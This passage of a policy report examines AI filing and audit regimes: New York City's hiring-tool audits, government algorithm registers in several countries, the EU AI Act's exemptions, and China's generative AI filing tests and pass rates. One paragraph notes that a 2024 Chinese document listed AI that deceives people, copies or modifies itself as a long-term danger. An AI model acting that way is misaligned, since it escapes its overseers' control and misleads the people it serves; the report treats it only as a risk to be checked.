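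women selected ÷ (women counted + *x*) ≤ women's true rate ≤ (women selected + *x*) ÷ (women counted + *x*)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. Suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. The women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 if none of the 50 advanced and 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6 if all of them did. With the men's rate at 0.5, the published ratio is 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

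In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants of unknown background belonged to one group. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and most of the groups left out are Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

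### What the city checked

In December 2025 the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but when the state auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

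Those 17 are potential violations, and one company can account for several, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The city picked the 32 from lists of companies that had already published something, compiled by Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works. Checking companies on those lists can uncover a bad audit but not a company that never commissioned one, so the 17 are not evidence about coverage.

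DCWP relied on complaints to find non-filers. It received two about automated hiring tools during the audit period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The auditors made test complaints through 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

Better routing of complaints would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part in the decision unless the employer has sent the required notice. An employer that ignores the audit duty is unlikely to send one, so the people best placed to complain are those who applied to employers that have at least partly complied.

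Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described an "education-first approach" and said that complaints had been few (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Technical staff in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have assessed the tools, but the auditors found that DCWP had largely failed to consult them.

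In its reply to the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, checks that employers renew their audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of what the city turned down is specific.

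These choices make the department's claim about non-compliance hard to accept. An agency that waits for complaints and loses most test complaints will find little non-compliance, however much there is. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it. They suggested starting with federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that name companies using hiring tools.

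The city's attitude has hardened since then, at least in general. Sam Levine became commissioner at the start of 2026, and his *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reported that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, the most in its history, although 409 were in post. He listed enforcement actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144, perhaps only because he had bigger settlements to announce. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) counted algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If employers follow that advice, the threat of enforcement may raise coverage before the department brings a case. A council bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office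 with its own complaint portal.

Other states have begun regulating hiring tools without copying New York's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that covers any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. This test is broader than New York's because a factor can be substantial without carrying the most weight. But Connecticut requires only notice to the people affected, not a bias audit. Illinois has required notice since January 2026 and prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect, though it has postponed the detailed rules on notices. A broader definition with a lighter duty may well bring in more employers than New York's law has, but it would produce far less information about each tool.

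### Governments counting their own systems

Coverage should be easier to measure in the public sector. A government can order its own departments to report which systems they use, has less reason to worry about rivals reading the entries, and can check the register against its spending records.

The Netherlands has come closest to a reliable figure. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies what AI they used and counted 433 systems. Only 5% were in the national algorithm register. The bodies reported their own systems, so the true share may have been lower. The register is voluntary, so these omissions broke no rule. A Dutch municipality with no entries may have no algorithms, or it may not have listed them yet.

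Britain's experience suggests that calling a register mandatory is not enough to fill it. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no central department had registered an AI system since registration became mandatory for them nine months earlier. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), and later that year roughly eighty. Most of them appeared after the press and Parliament had begun to ask about the gaps, as one would expect if the duty carries no penalty, though departments may have been preparing them all along. Britain has not published a complete list of the AI tools its departments use, so eighty records could cover most of those tools or a small fraction.

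American federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found that 15 of the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Because all 20 agencies had filed something, counting the agencies that filed would have shown full coverage.

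California shows how much a definition can reduce the number of systems that agencies report. A 2023 law requires the state to list the high-risk automated systems its agencies use, meaning those that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with serious consequences, such as access to housing, jobs or credit. CalMatters, a news site that covers the state government, reported in 2025 that officials had asked nearly 200 state bodies and none had declared such a system. Yet the prison service scores inmates on their likelihood of reoffending, and the unemployment agency had used software to score claims for fraud. An agency can reason that a score only informs an official's decision, much as an employer in New York can reason that the interview counts for more. But the California agencies did respond, and their report of zero is arguably worse than no response because it looks like a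 finding that they use no high-risk systems.

New York City has had the same trouble with its own tools. State auditors reported in August 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI and relied on agencies to report what they used, according to the magazine City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Both statements can be true, because agencies may have bought more tools as well as reported more.

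These governments mostly ask each agency to list the systems its staff can recall, then publish the list. Checking that list against purchasing records, as an auditor would, could catch many of the tools that agencies buy. It would miss software that an agency wrote itself and AI features that a supplier switched on in a product the agency already had.

### Europe's way out, and the record it leaves

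The EU's AI Act also lets providers decide whether their systems are high-risk, but it requires them to disclose that decision. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and treats AI systems for those uses as high-risk by default. A provider may still conclude that its system poses no significant risk if it meets one of four conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories; improves work that a person has already finished; looks for departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review; or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment.

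However, a system that profiles people, which broadly means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Software that ranks applicants by predicted performance profiles them. If a recruiter gives the ranking less weight than the interview, New York's law could stop applying to the tool, but the tool would still be high-risk in Europe. The European test depends mainly on what the software is for and what it does, which the provider knows when it sells the product, while New York's depends on what each customer later does with the score.

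A provider that claims an exemption must register the system and must also write down its reasoning before it sells the system. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have abolished the registration but kept the written assessment. The Commission argued that companies should not have to file systems that they themselves have assessed as low-risk. That is reasonable if the assessment is right. But the companies most likely to get it wrong, or to stretch it, would not have been on any authority's list, and officials can ask for an assessment only after learning that the system exists.

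The final text kept the registration duty, which lets officials see which systems providers claim are exempt. If there were 1,000 systems for the listed uses, providers might register 300 as high-risk, claim an exemption for 500 and say nothing about the other 200. Officials could then see 800 systems and test a sample of the 500 claims. Without the duty, they would see only 300. As with New York's null compliance, they could not tell which of the other 700 had been carefully assessed and which came from providers who had never read the Act.

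Registration does nothing about the 200 unfiled systems, but the Act has another check for some of them. Before using a high-risk system, a public authority must check that it is in the database, and must not use it if it is missing. A provider that wants government customers therefore has a commercial reason to register. Most private employers and lenders have no such duty under the Act, so an unregistered hiring tool could stay on sale until a regulator, a competitor or a rejected applicant noticed. The first real test will come after 2 December 2027, when the duties for these uses begin.

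## Does preparing a filing change how an organisation works?

Thin entries and missing filings matter less if the main benefit of a filing regime comes from preparing the entry, whether or not anybody reads it. Most of the evidence on this comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch government introduced its register after a childcare benefits scandal in which authorities used algorithms to help identify suspected fraudsters and thousands of people were falsely accused (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

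### The disciplining effect

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) studied 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people. Some worked for the public organisations that fill in the registers, and the rest for the oversight authorities and watchdogs, such as campaign groups, that are meant to read them. This is the study that found a fundamental rights assessment in only 5% of Dutch entries. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that the registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that keep them.

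The supposed benefit of registration is a "disciplining effect", which Peljto and colleagues summarise as making civil servants think about whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the phrase suggests. Nieuwenhuizen calls it "potential" in the abstract. In an earlier talk in *AI Registers for Public Organizations*, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) reported on the first 20 interviews. Only six interviewees were managers responsible for a register, who could describe what it had done inside their own organisation. The other 14 came from oversight authorities and watchdogs. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet quote one interviewee on discipline, who predicted that the effect "would also apply to algorithms" rather than reporting that it had.

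The same interviewee expected officials to behave better because people could see that they were doing their jobs properly. The slide with this quotation is titled "Panopticon", after a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard may be watching. On this account, officials behave better because the entry is published, not because they have to write it. But the most likely readers told Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of little use to them, and officials who know this have little reason to feel watched.

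The watchdogs complained partly that nobody had decided what the register was for. One interviewee recalled that the original goal was to let citizens check for unlawful discrimination. It had since become "a very elusive goal" of more transparency, so nobody could say which information it required. Interviewees also wanted different information. One needed to know only whether an organisation was running algorithms at all, while another wanted to see how a system was structured, maintained and checked. In a 2023 user study for the Algoritmeregister, the national register, participants' first request was for fewer empty and badly completed fields.

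Only 5% of entries include a rights assessment, which is fewer than one might expect if preparing an entry reliably made officials think about rights. The figure is not decisive, because many of the tools are minor and an office can consider rights without a formal assessment. Individual entries can be stronger evidence. In September 2025, the Algorithm Register listed a facial comparison tool as "impactful" and in use, but the entry's impact assessment field was empty. The tool is used to catch people registering with a lookalike's identity.

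### From inventory to entry

van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers*, studied how the register affected six Dutch public organisations from the inside, and used the cases to propose a standard procedure. The 2023 talk sets it out in six steps. An organisation lists the algorithms it has, sorts them by risk, documents them internally, reviews the text, publishes it and then keeps it up to date until the algorithm retires.

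Four of the six steps come before publication, which fits the idea that most of the benefit is internal. However, the procedure is a recommendation, and not all the organisations worked this way. Some regarded the register as "just an endpoint", others as a way of governing their algorithms. An organisation that treats the register as an endpoint writes the entry too late for it to affect any decision. *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector*, a companion paper, describes register practices as variable and rarely mature.

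The most concrete account of a change comes from the Dutch consumer and competition authority, which had 15 algorithms in the register by February 2026. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), Kari Spijker, the authority's specialist in algorithm governance, says that registering forced staff to decide what counted as an algorithm and prompted them to update and expand their internal list. This is an improvement, because an organisation cannot manage the risks of algorithms it does not know it runs. But the interview appeared on a government site that promotes the register, and Spijker does not mention any algorithm that the authority altered as a result.

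The Dutch justice ministry described a similar effort in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A project group set up in 2023 has guided the ministry's organisations from listing their algorithms to publishing descriptions of them, with help in writing plain-language texts and two publication rounds a year. Like the consumer authority, these organisations mostly began with algorithms they already had. Describing an old tool can reveal that nobody is responsible for it, but comes too late to influence its original design. The Dutch standard allows but does not require registration before deployment.

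### One assessment from the inside

Outsiders can seldom compare a register entry with the assessment behind it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) did so at an unnamed Dutch municipality. They looked at Avola, software that turns the written conditions for welfare benefits into rules and recommends whether an applicant qualifies. A caseworker makes the final decision.

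Staff in this municipality told the researchers that they report the assessment results to the aldermen, the local politicians who commissioned both Avola and the register. The aldermen rely on those results when they approve or reject a system before deployment.

The public entry contains only "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", meaning that the municipality had completed a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment. In the full rights assessment, the municipality was asked which measures of error it used to evaluate Avola. It answered that errors happen, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It also mentioned "legal tests" before deployment without saying what they tested. The assessment form is designed for discussion with citizens and outside groups, but the municipality lacked the capacity to involve them.

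de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, and they attribute the gaps to a lack of expertise or resources, based on an interview with one of the staff. Avola's developer may also have tested it more thoroughly than the municipality wrote down. Still, an alderman reading this assessment would have learned that staff had filled in the form, but not how often Avola gets a case wrong. The form asked the right question, and the municipality could complete it without measuring anything.

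### Canada's scored questionnaire

The answers in a filing carry more weight in Canada's federal government, because they determine what a department must do next. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. This applies to any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025).

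The department first answers an online questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, covering the system's design, algorithm, type of decision, impact and data. The weighted answers add up to a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the directive sets the duties for each level.

One of these duties is to get approval. *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated draft of official guidance from the Government of Canada, requires no approval at Level I. Projects at Levels II and III need approval from a government-wide board that reviews technology plans, and projects at Level IV also need specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The department must publish the final results of the assessment and update the assessment on a schedule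 and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

A score with consequences gives a department a reason to change its system, but also its answers. Suppose Level I ends at 30 points, an invented figure, and a department's draft answers score 32. The department could change the product by no longer using a sensitive kind of data, or change only the form by describing the decision as less serious than it had at first. Either might bring the score below 30, and under the draft guidance the system would then need no approval.

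Even an honest answer can be uninformative. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning model that prioritises a backlog of employment insurance cases. Asked how it will keep the system confined to the client needs it has identified, the department first cites the rule as its safeguard, saying that strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines is crucial.

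No published study seems to measure how many departments complete the assessment when they should, or how it affects their systems. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials have repeatedly revised the criteria and the scoring method and call the assessment a work in progress. The revisions are sensible, but they make results from different years hard to compare, since the same system might have scored differently.

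Canada's new federal AI register does not provide the missing completion rate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the first edition, released in November 2025, and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of these may make no decisions about clients and so need no assessment. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would therefore understate compliance, perhaps by a lot.

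### Has an assessment ever stopped a system?

Documented cases of a filing leading an organisation to change or drop a system are hard to find, and the likely ones lack a proven cause. The Dutch Algorithm Register has an entry for "Smart check", a tool for screening benefit applications. The entry lists three impact assessments and shows that the tool is no longer in use, but gives no reason. An assessment, a failed trial or a new policy could have ended its use. Another Dutch ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its count of algorithms to register may change because organisations redesign some and stop using others. The ministry rechecks its entries at least once a year, but it does not link any redesign or withdrawal to those checks. In the municipality studied by de Troya and colleagues, aldermen can reject a system based on an assessment, but the paper describes no case in which they did.

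This is weak evidence that assessments have no effect, because successes would be hard to see. If a Canadian department redesigned a risky system after a first attempt at the questionnaire, the public would see only the final, lower score. An idea that officials dropped halfway through an assessment might never reach a register. Researchers would need the earlier drafts and the matching versions of the system to find such cases.

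Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group that studied ten municipalities, wants the law to make them publish their impact assessments and rejects the argument that this would reveal sensitive information. Publication would at least expose answers like the one about Avola's errors. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in September 2025 that it had asked its internal audit service to test whether register entries are accurate and complete. Such a test could improve the entries a lot without showing whether anyone changed an algorithm.

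Some testimony suggests that organisations change a system's risk label instead of the system itself. Ewout Irrgang of the Netherlands Court of Audit told a Dutch broadcaster in 2024 that there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a lower classification would spare them the stricter EU rules.

### Theatre and side effects

Some critics think registers do harm. Peljto and colleagues recount the argument of Cath and Jansen, who studied the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki. At the time, the two registers listed a handful of systems, such as chatbots and parking control, and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Cath and Jansen called this "ethics theater", a visible measure that gives a false sense of oversight. They also argued that choosing what to leave out is political.

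Nieuwenhuizen found in interviews that public organisations disclose selectively, which supports part of this argument. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. But the claim that registers contain only harmless systems fits later Dutch practice less well. Avola and Smart check, which both deal with welfare benefits, have entries. The national register has also grown and lists about 1,450 entries from 513 organisations, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

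Preparing an entry can make an official look up a system's legal basis, even if the entry misleads the public. That benefit is lost if officials notice that nobody reads the entries and stop taking the work seriously. One interviewee in the 2023 talk had seen something similar when organisations wanted a register but would not pay for its upkeep, and it became "a kind of token gesture". Nobody seems to have followed the same offices for long enough to find out how common this is.

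In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) worry instead that an organisation must divide its work into steps it can record, and that people then adapt their behaviour to the record. One of their examples is office attendance. When employers count badge swipes, some employees swipe in, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which means also tracking when people leave.

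They also surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, recruited online from 21 countries. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour. One reported that colleagues had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and one described staff altering data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

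These answers are about record-keeping in general rather than filings specifically. 74% of respondents said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, but only 31% mentioned legal compliance. Records that engineers use every day probably change their work more than a form for a regulator does, so the 58% likely overstates the effect of a filing rule. The survey also has no comparison group and relies on what people remember.

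The worry about records does fit the Dutch and Canadian material. Avola's entry records that an assessment took place but doesn't give the system's error rate, which is harder to produce. Das and colleagues found that Canadian entries describe the technology but contain little about staff training, human judgement or how officials handle uncertainty.

A record can weaken the safeguard it documents. Avola's entry stresses that caseworkers have the final say. At a workshop run by de Troya and colleagues, a legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that the entry cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing with the software is easier. The researchers did not observe caseworkers, so this is only a plausible risk.

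Apart from the survey, all this evidence concerns public bodies, which mostly described their own conduct. They also mostly use algorithms instead of selling them. An outside contractor built Avola, so the officials who wrote its entry could ask for changes or stop using the system, but they could not rewrite the system themselves. A private developer's staff could rewrite their own system, but they would also have stronger reasons to keep a fault out of the filing. Several of the people Chappidi and colleagues surveyed already worried about leaks of their organisation's records, and one said leaked data could help competitors.

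## How does China review a generative AI filing, and does it reject any?

A company that wants a generative AI filing in China has to give officials access to the model, so they can try the chatbot before the public does. The Dutch aldermen, by contrast, relied only on what their staff told them about how well Avola worked. With this access, Chinese officials' review should be at least as likely to change products as official review anywhere else.

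The 2023 rules do not describe this review. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 and from the technical standards companies use to test their models beforehand. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and they warned that the procedure kept changing, so two companies applying three months apart could have different experiences.

### From the first form to the filing number

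A company with a new chatbot normally starts with the ordinary algorithm filing. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, that both the company that offers a generative product and the company that supplies its technology may have to file. The requirement applies if the product could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Some products need only this filing.

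A generative service for the public usually has to make a second filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how that filing starts. Some said the company applies, while others said it waits for the CAC to ask. It is also unclear which services count as public. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret the term broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers.

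The company then tests its own model and submits the results with its other documents. If it does the assessment in-house, the 2024 guidance requires its legal representative, the manager responsible for the whole assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part to sign the report.

Next, the company creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, and officials question the model before launch. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retunes the model and the officials try again, sometimes over several rounds. Nobody outside knows which questions they ask. Some lawyers said the CAC had contracted out the testing, but nobody could say to whom. Some sources said the provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward the papers to Beijing; practice may vary by province.

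Once the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing, the service receives a number. Provincial offices announce new filings on their WeChat accounts on a rolling basis, and the central CAC lists them together in periodic notices. In its latest notice, the CAC also tells providers to display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's information page. Officials appear to stay in touch with the company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

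Many products go through a shorter process. If an application only calls a model that has already completed the filing, the local internet office registers the application, and the provider displays a different kind of number. The process is presumably shorter because the authorities have already examined the underlying model. But a homework helper and a virtual girlfriend can run on the same model with very different instructions, and officials would learn little about either by testing the model alone.

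### The tests in the national standard

The company's own tests follow GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect in November 2025. The standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The main pass marks are the same in both.

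| What the company checks | 2025 standard | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Exclude it if over 5% of its content is illegal or harmful | Same |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images; 96% must pass | 4,000 items in all; 96% |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type; 98% must pass | 10% of all data; 98% |
| Personal data in the training set | 4,000 items; none may lack consent or another legal basis | Consent needed, but no sampling test |
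| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Same |
| Ordinary answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000; 90% of answers must pass | Same |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500; it must refuse 95% | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500; it may refuse at most 5% | Same |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | Keyword checks, safety logs and updates on the device | No separate rules |
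| Another company's foundation model | No clause | Must already have a filing |

An item or answer passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are grouped under China's "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

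The tests cover political and discrimination risks most heavily. Each of the 17 risks in those two groups needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, compared with 20 for each of the other risks, and the list of questions to refuse is only required to cover those 17. The written tests are therefore consistent with the lawyers' view that content control comes first.

A nervous company might try to pass by making its model refuse anything to do with China. The limit on over-refusal is meant to prevent this. The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and a model that turned down more than 15 of 300 such questions would fail. On paper, then, officials want a model that can discuss Chinese politics acceptably, which is harder to build than one that changes the subject. (How the finished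 models behave is a separate matter.)

The test of ordinary answers is lenient enough that a model could pass it while getting half the political questions wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 100 may contain a listed risk. Suppose a company's bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, with only the minimum 50 on each of the eight risks in the political group. Those 400 questions are a fifth of the bank, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. If 100 of the answers to those contained a listed risk and no other answers did, the model would pass. It would still have to pass the refusal test and the officials' own questions.

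The new check on personal data is far stricter. If just one item in every thousand contained personal details without a legal basis, a random sample of 4,000 would include no such items less than 2% of the time (0.999 to the power of 4,000). Few developers who train models on large amounts of web text could be confident of passing the check honestly. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

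Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, had similar doubts about an earlier draft. Chinese lawyers said the rules on tracing training data were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Officials can question a model through a test account, but they cannot tell from its answers what data it was trained on. The data rules probably affect companies' paperwork more than the data they use for training.

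The output tests are more likely to affect the product. The standard defines generated content as the model's output before any further processing. Read literally, that definition means a company cannot pass the 90% test by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail, and has to retrain the model instead. But an official with an ordinary test account would probably see the finished service with its filters on, so the company could still satisfy that official with a filter.

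### Who marks the exam?

Developers run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody had done so by 2024. Developers also write the questions, within the required categories, and nothing prevents them from tuning the model on those questions first. The standard suggests that they keep a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but it means that a high score shows how well the model handles questions the developer already knew about.

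The draft standard that Bit Wise examined required only simple questions and answers, with no deliberate attempt to trick the model. The final standard still uses question banks for its pass marks. It also suggests a bank of risky questions, including some that can draw bad answers from the model. This is closer to an adversarial test, but it is an example of good practice and has no pass mark.

The standard is also "recommended", which means it has no legal force. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division, Huawei's cloud division and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies, so some of the companies under review helped set the tests. Their involvement may have kept the pass marks achievable, but it also gave the drafting group people who knew what a test could measure.

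The provincial offices seem to ask for more than the written standard requires. NetEase, an internet company that sells help with these filings, advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial reason to make the process sound demanding. Still, its advice on the refusal rate makes sense even if officials apply the written threshold exactly, because a model that refuses 95% of the questions overall could score lower on a random sample of them.

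Suppose a model would refuse a fraction *p* of all the questions it ought to refuse. An examiner draws 300 of them at random, and the model passes if it refuses at least 95%, which is 285. If the questions are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of refusing exactly 285, 286 and so on up to 300:

P(pass) = Σ (300 choose *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*), for *k* from 285 to 300

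The chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1 − P)³, if each attempt uses fresh questions and the company changes nothing in between.

| True refusal rate | Passes on one attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 28% | 63% |
| 95% | 57% | 92% |
| 97% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

On a 300-question test, a model that only just meets the 95% threshold would fail more than two times in five. A model at 97% would almost never fail, so a careful company would aim for that anyway. A model at 94% has better than even odds of passing at least once in three tries without any improvement. Larger samples would help, since with 1,000 questions the 94% model would pass a single test only about 10% of the time.

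Real rounds of review differ from this because the company retunes the model between attempts, and officials may notice if it hasn't. The numbers mainly apply to models close to the passing line. A model that refused only 80% of the questions would have practically no chance on any attempt, so the company would have to change it. Even a rather loose test can therefore force large changes to badly tuned models, while doing little to distinguish a model that refuses 94% of the questions from one that refuses 96%.

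### What the 2025 standard left out

The 2024 document instructed providers to watch for long-term dangers, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for any of these. Bit Wise noticed that the May 2024 draft of the national standard had dropped the passage, and the final version does not restore it. The standard's pass marks have little to do with these dangers, though a foreign reader who hears that China tests its models for "safety" before launch may assume that the tests cover them.

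The clause on foundation models is also gone. It required a company building on someone else's model to use one that had already completed the filing, which some people read as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. Some Chinese lawyers believed a company could still fine-tune a foreign model heavily, show that the result met the requirements and obtain a filing for it. Dropping the clause removes one obstacle, but the company still has to get the resulting service through review.

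A third change is in how unmet requirements affect the result. Under the 2024 document, a company could report that it had not met a requirement, explain why and describe its planned fix, and the overall verdict would be that it "partially" met the requirements. Under the 2025 standard, each item is either compliant or non-compliant, and a few items are optional. This makes reports easier to compare, but it may also give companies less reason to admit a weakness, because explaining it no longer earns them a middle grade.

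### Registration or licence?

Zhang's view that many firms merely register fits the written rules, which do not require anyone to wait for permission. But Sheehan's comparison with a licence is clearly more accurate for a company that wants to offer its own model to the public, because in practice it needs approval before it launches. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had come first and that formal law-making might follow.

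Since then, however, a growing share of new services has taken the lighter route. The table combines official figures from several sources. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the number of filings for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces the totals for the end of June 2026, and the rest come from the CAC's latest notice. Some rows are the difference between two published totals.

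| Period | Filings completed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | No separate figure |
| 2024 | 238 | 105 by the end of the year |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | 163 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total at 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first half of 2026, filings outnumbered local registrations by about three to two. In September and October, local registrations outnumbered filings by a larger ratio. If the many firms Zhang refers to now mostly build on someone else's model, the description fits them well, and their number grows every month.

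So China licenses models and registers most of the applications built on them. Perhaps the CAC intended this. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for the riskier ones. That August, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and lower its cost to companies. The lighter route has much the same effect, but it sorts products by whether they use their own model, which is only loosely related to their risk.

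Unlike ordinary licensing, the Chinese procedure also has no clear moment of decision. A licence applicant can normally expect an approval or a refusal, and can challenge a refusal, but a company whose filing is still "in process" has no decision to challenge.

### Has any filing been rejected?

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can say how many it has turned down. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really "fail". If its model does not pass, the company adjusts it and tries again, and some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

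This makes the absence of known rejections almost meaningless. If 100 companies applied, 60 might get a number after some retuning, 25 might still be retuning a year later, and 15 might run out of money or patience and give up. The official list would show 60 successes, and the authority could truthfully say it had rejected nobody. The 15 that gave up would have been rejected in effect, but would have no document showing it.

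In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 large models in the country and found that about 45% had completed the filing. That figure is out of date, since the CAC has accepted over a thousand services since then. It also isn't a pass rate, because the count covered all existing models, and many of their makers may not have applied. Research institutions had developed 60 of the models and perhaps never meant to put them online. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56% of the other 245 would have completed the filing. The rest would include models still under review, models for internal use and models whose makers were waiting to see how others fared.

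Calculating a real pass rate would require knowing how many companies applied in a given month and what had happened to each a year later. The number of rounds each company went through would be even more useful, since a model that passed on the third attempt has probably changed more than one that passed on the first. The CAC must have most of this data.

The growth in filings is hard to interpret. The monthly average rose from about 20 in 2024 to about 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment interpreted the early part of this rise as a sign that officials had grown confident they could control what models say. That is plausible, but the CAC may also have become faster, or companies may have learned what it wants. Comparing with 2023 exaggerates the increase because the rules came out in July of that year.

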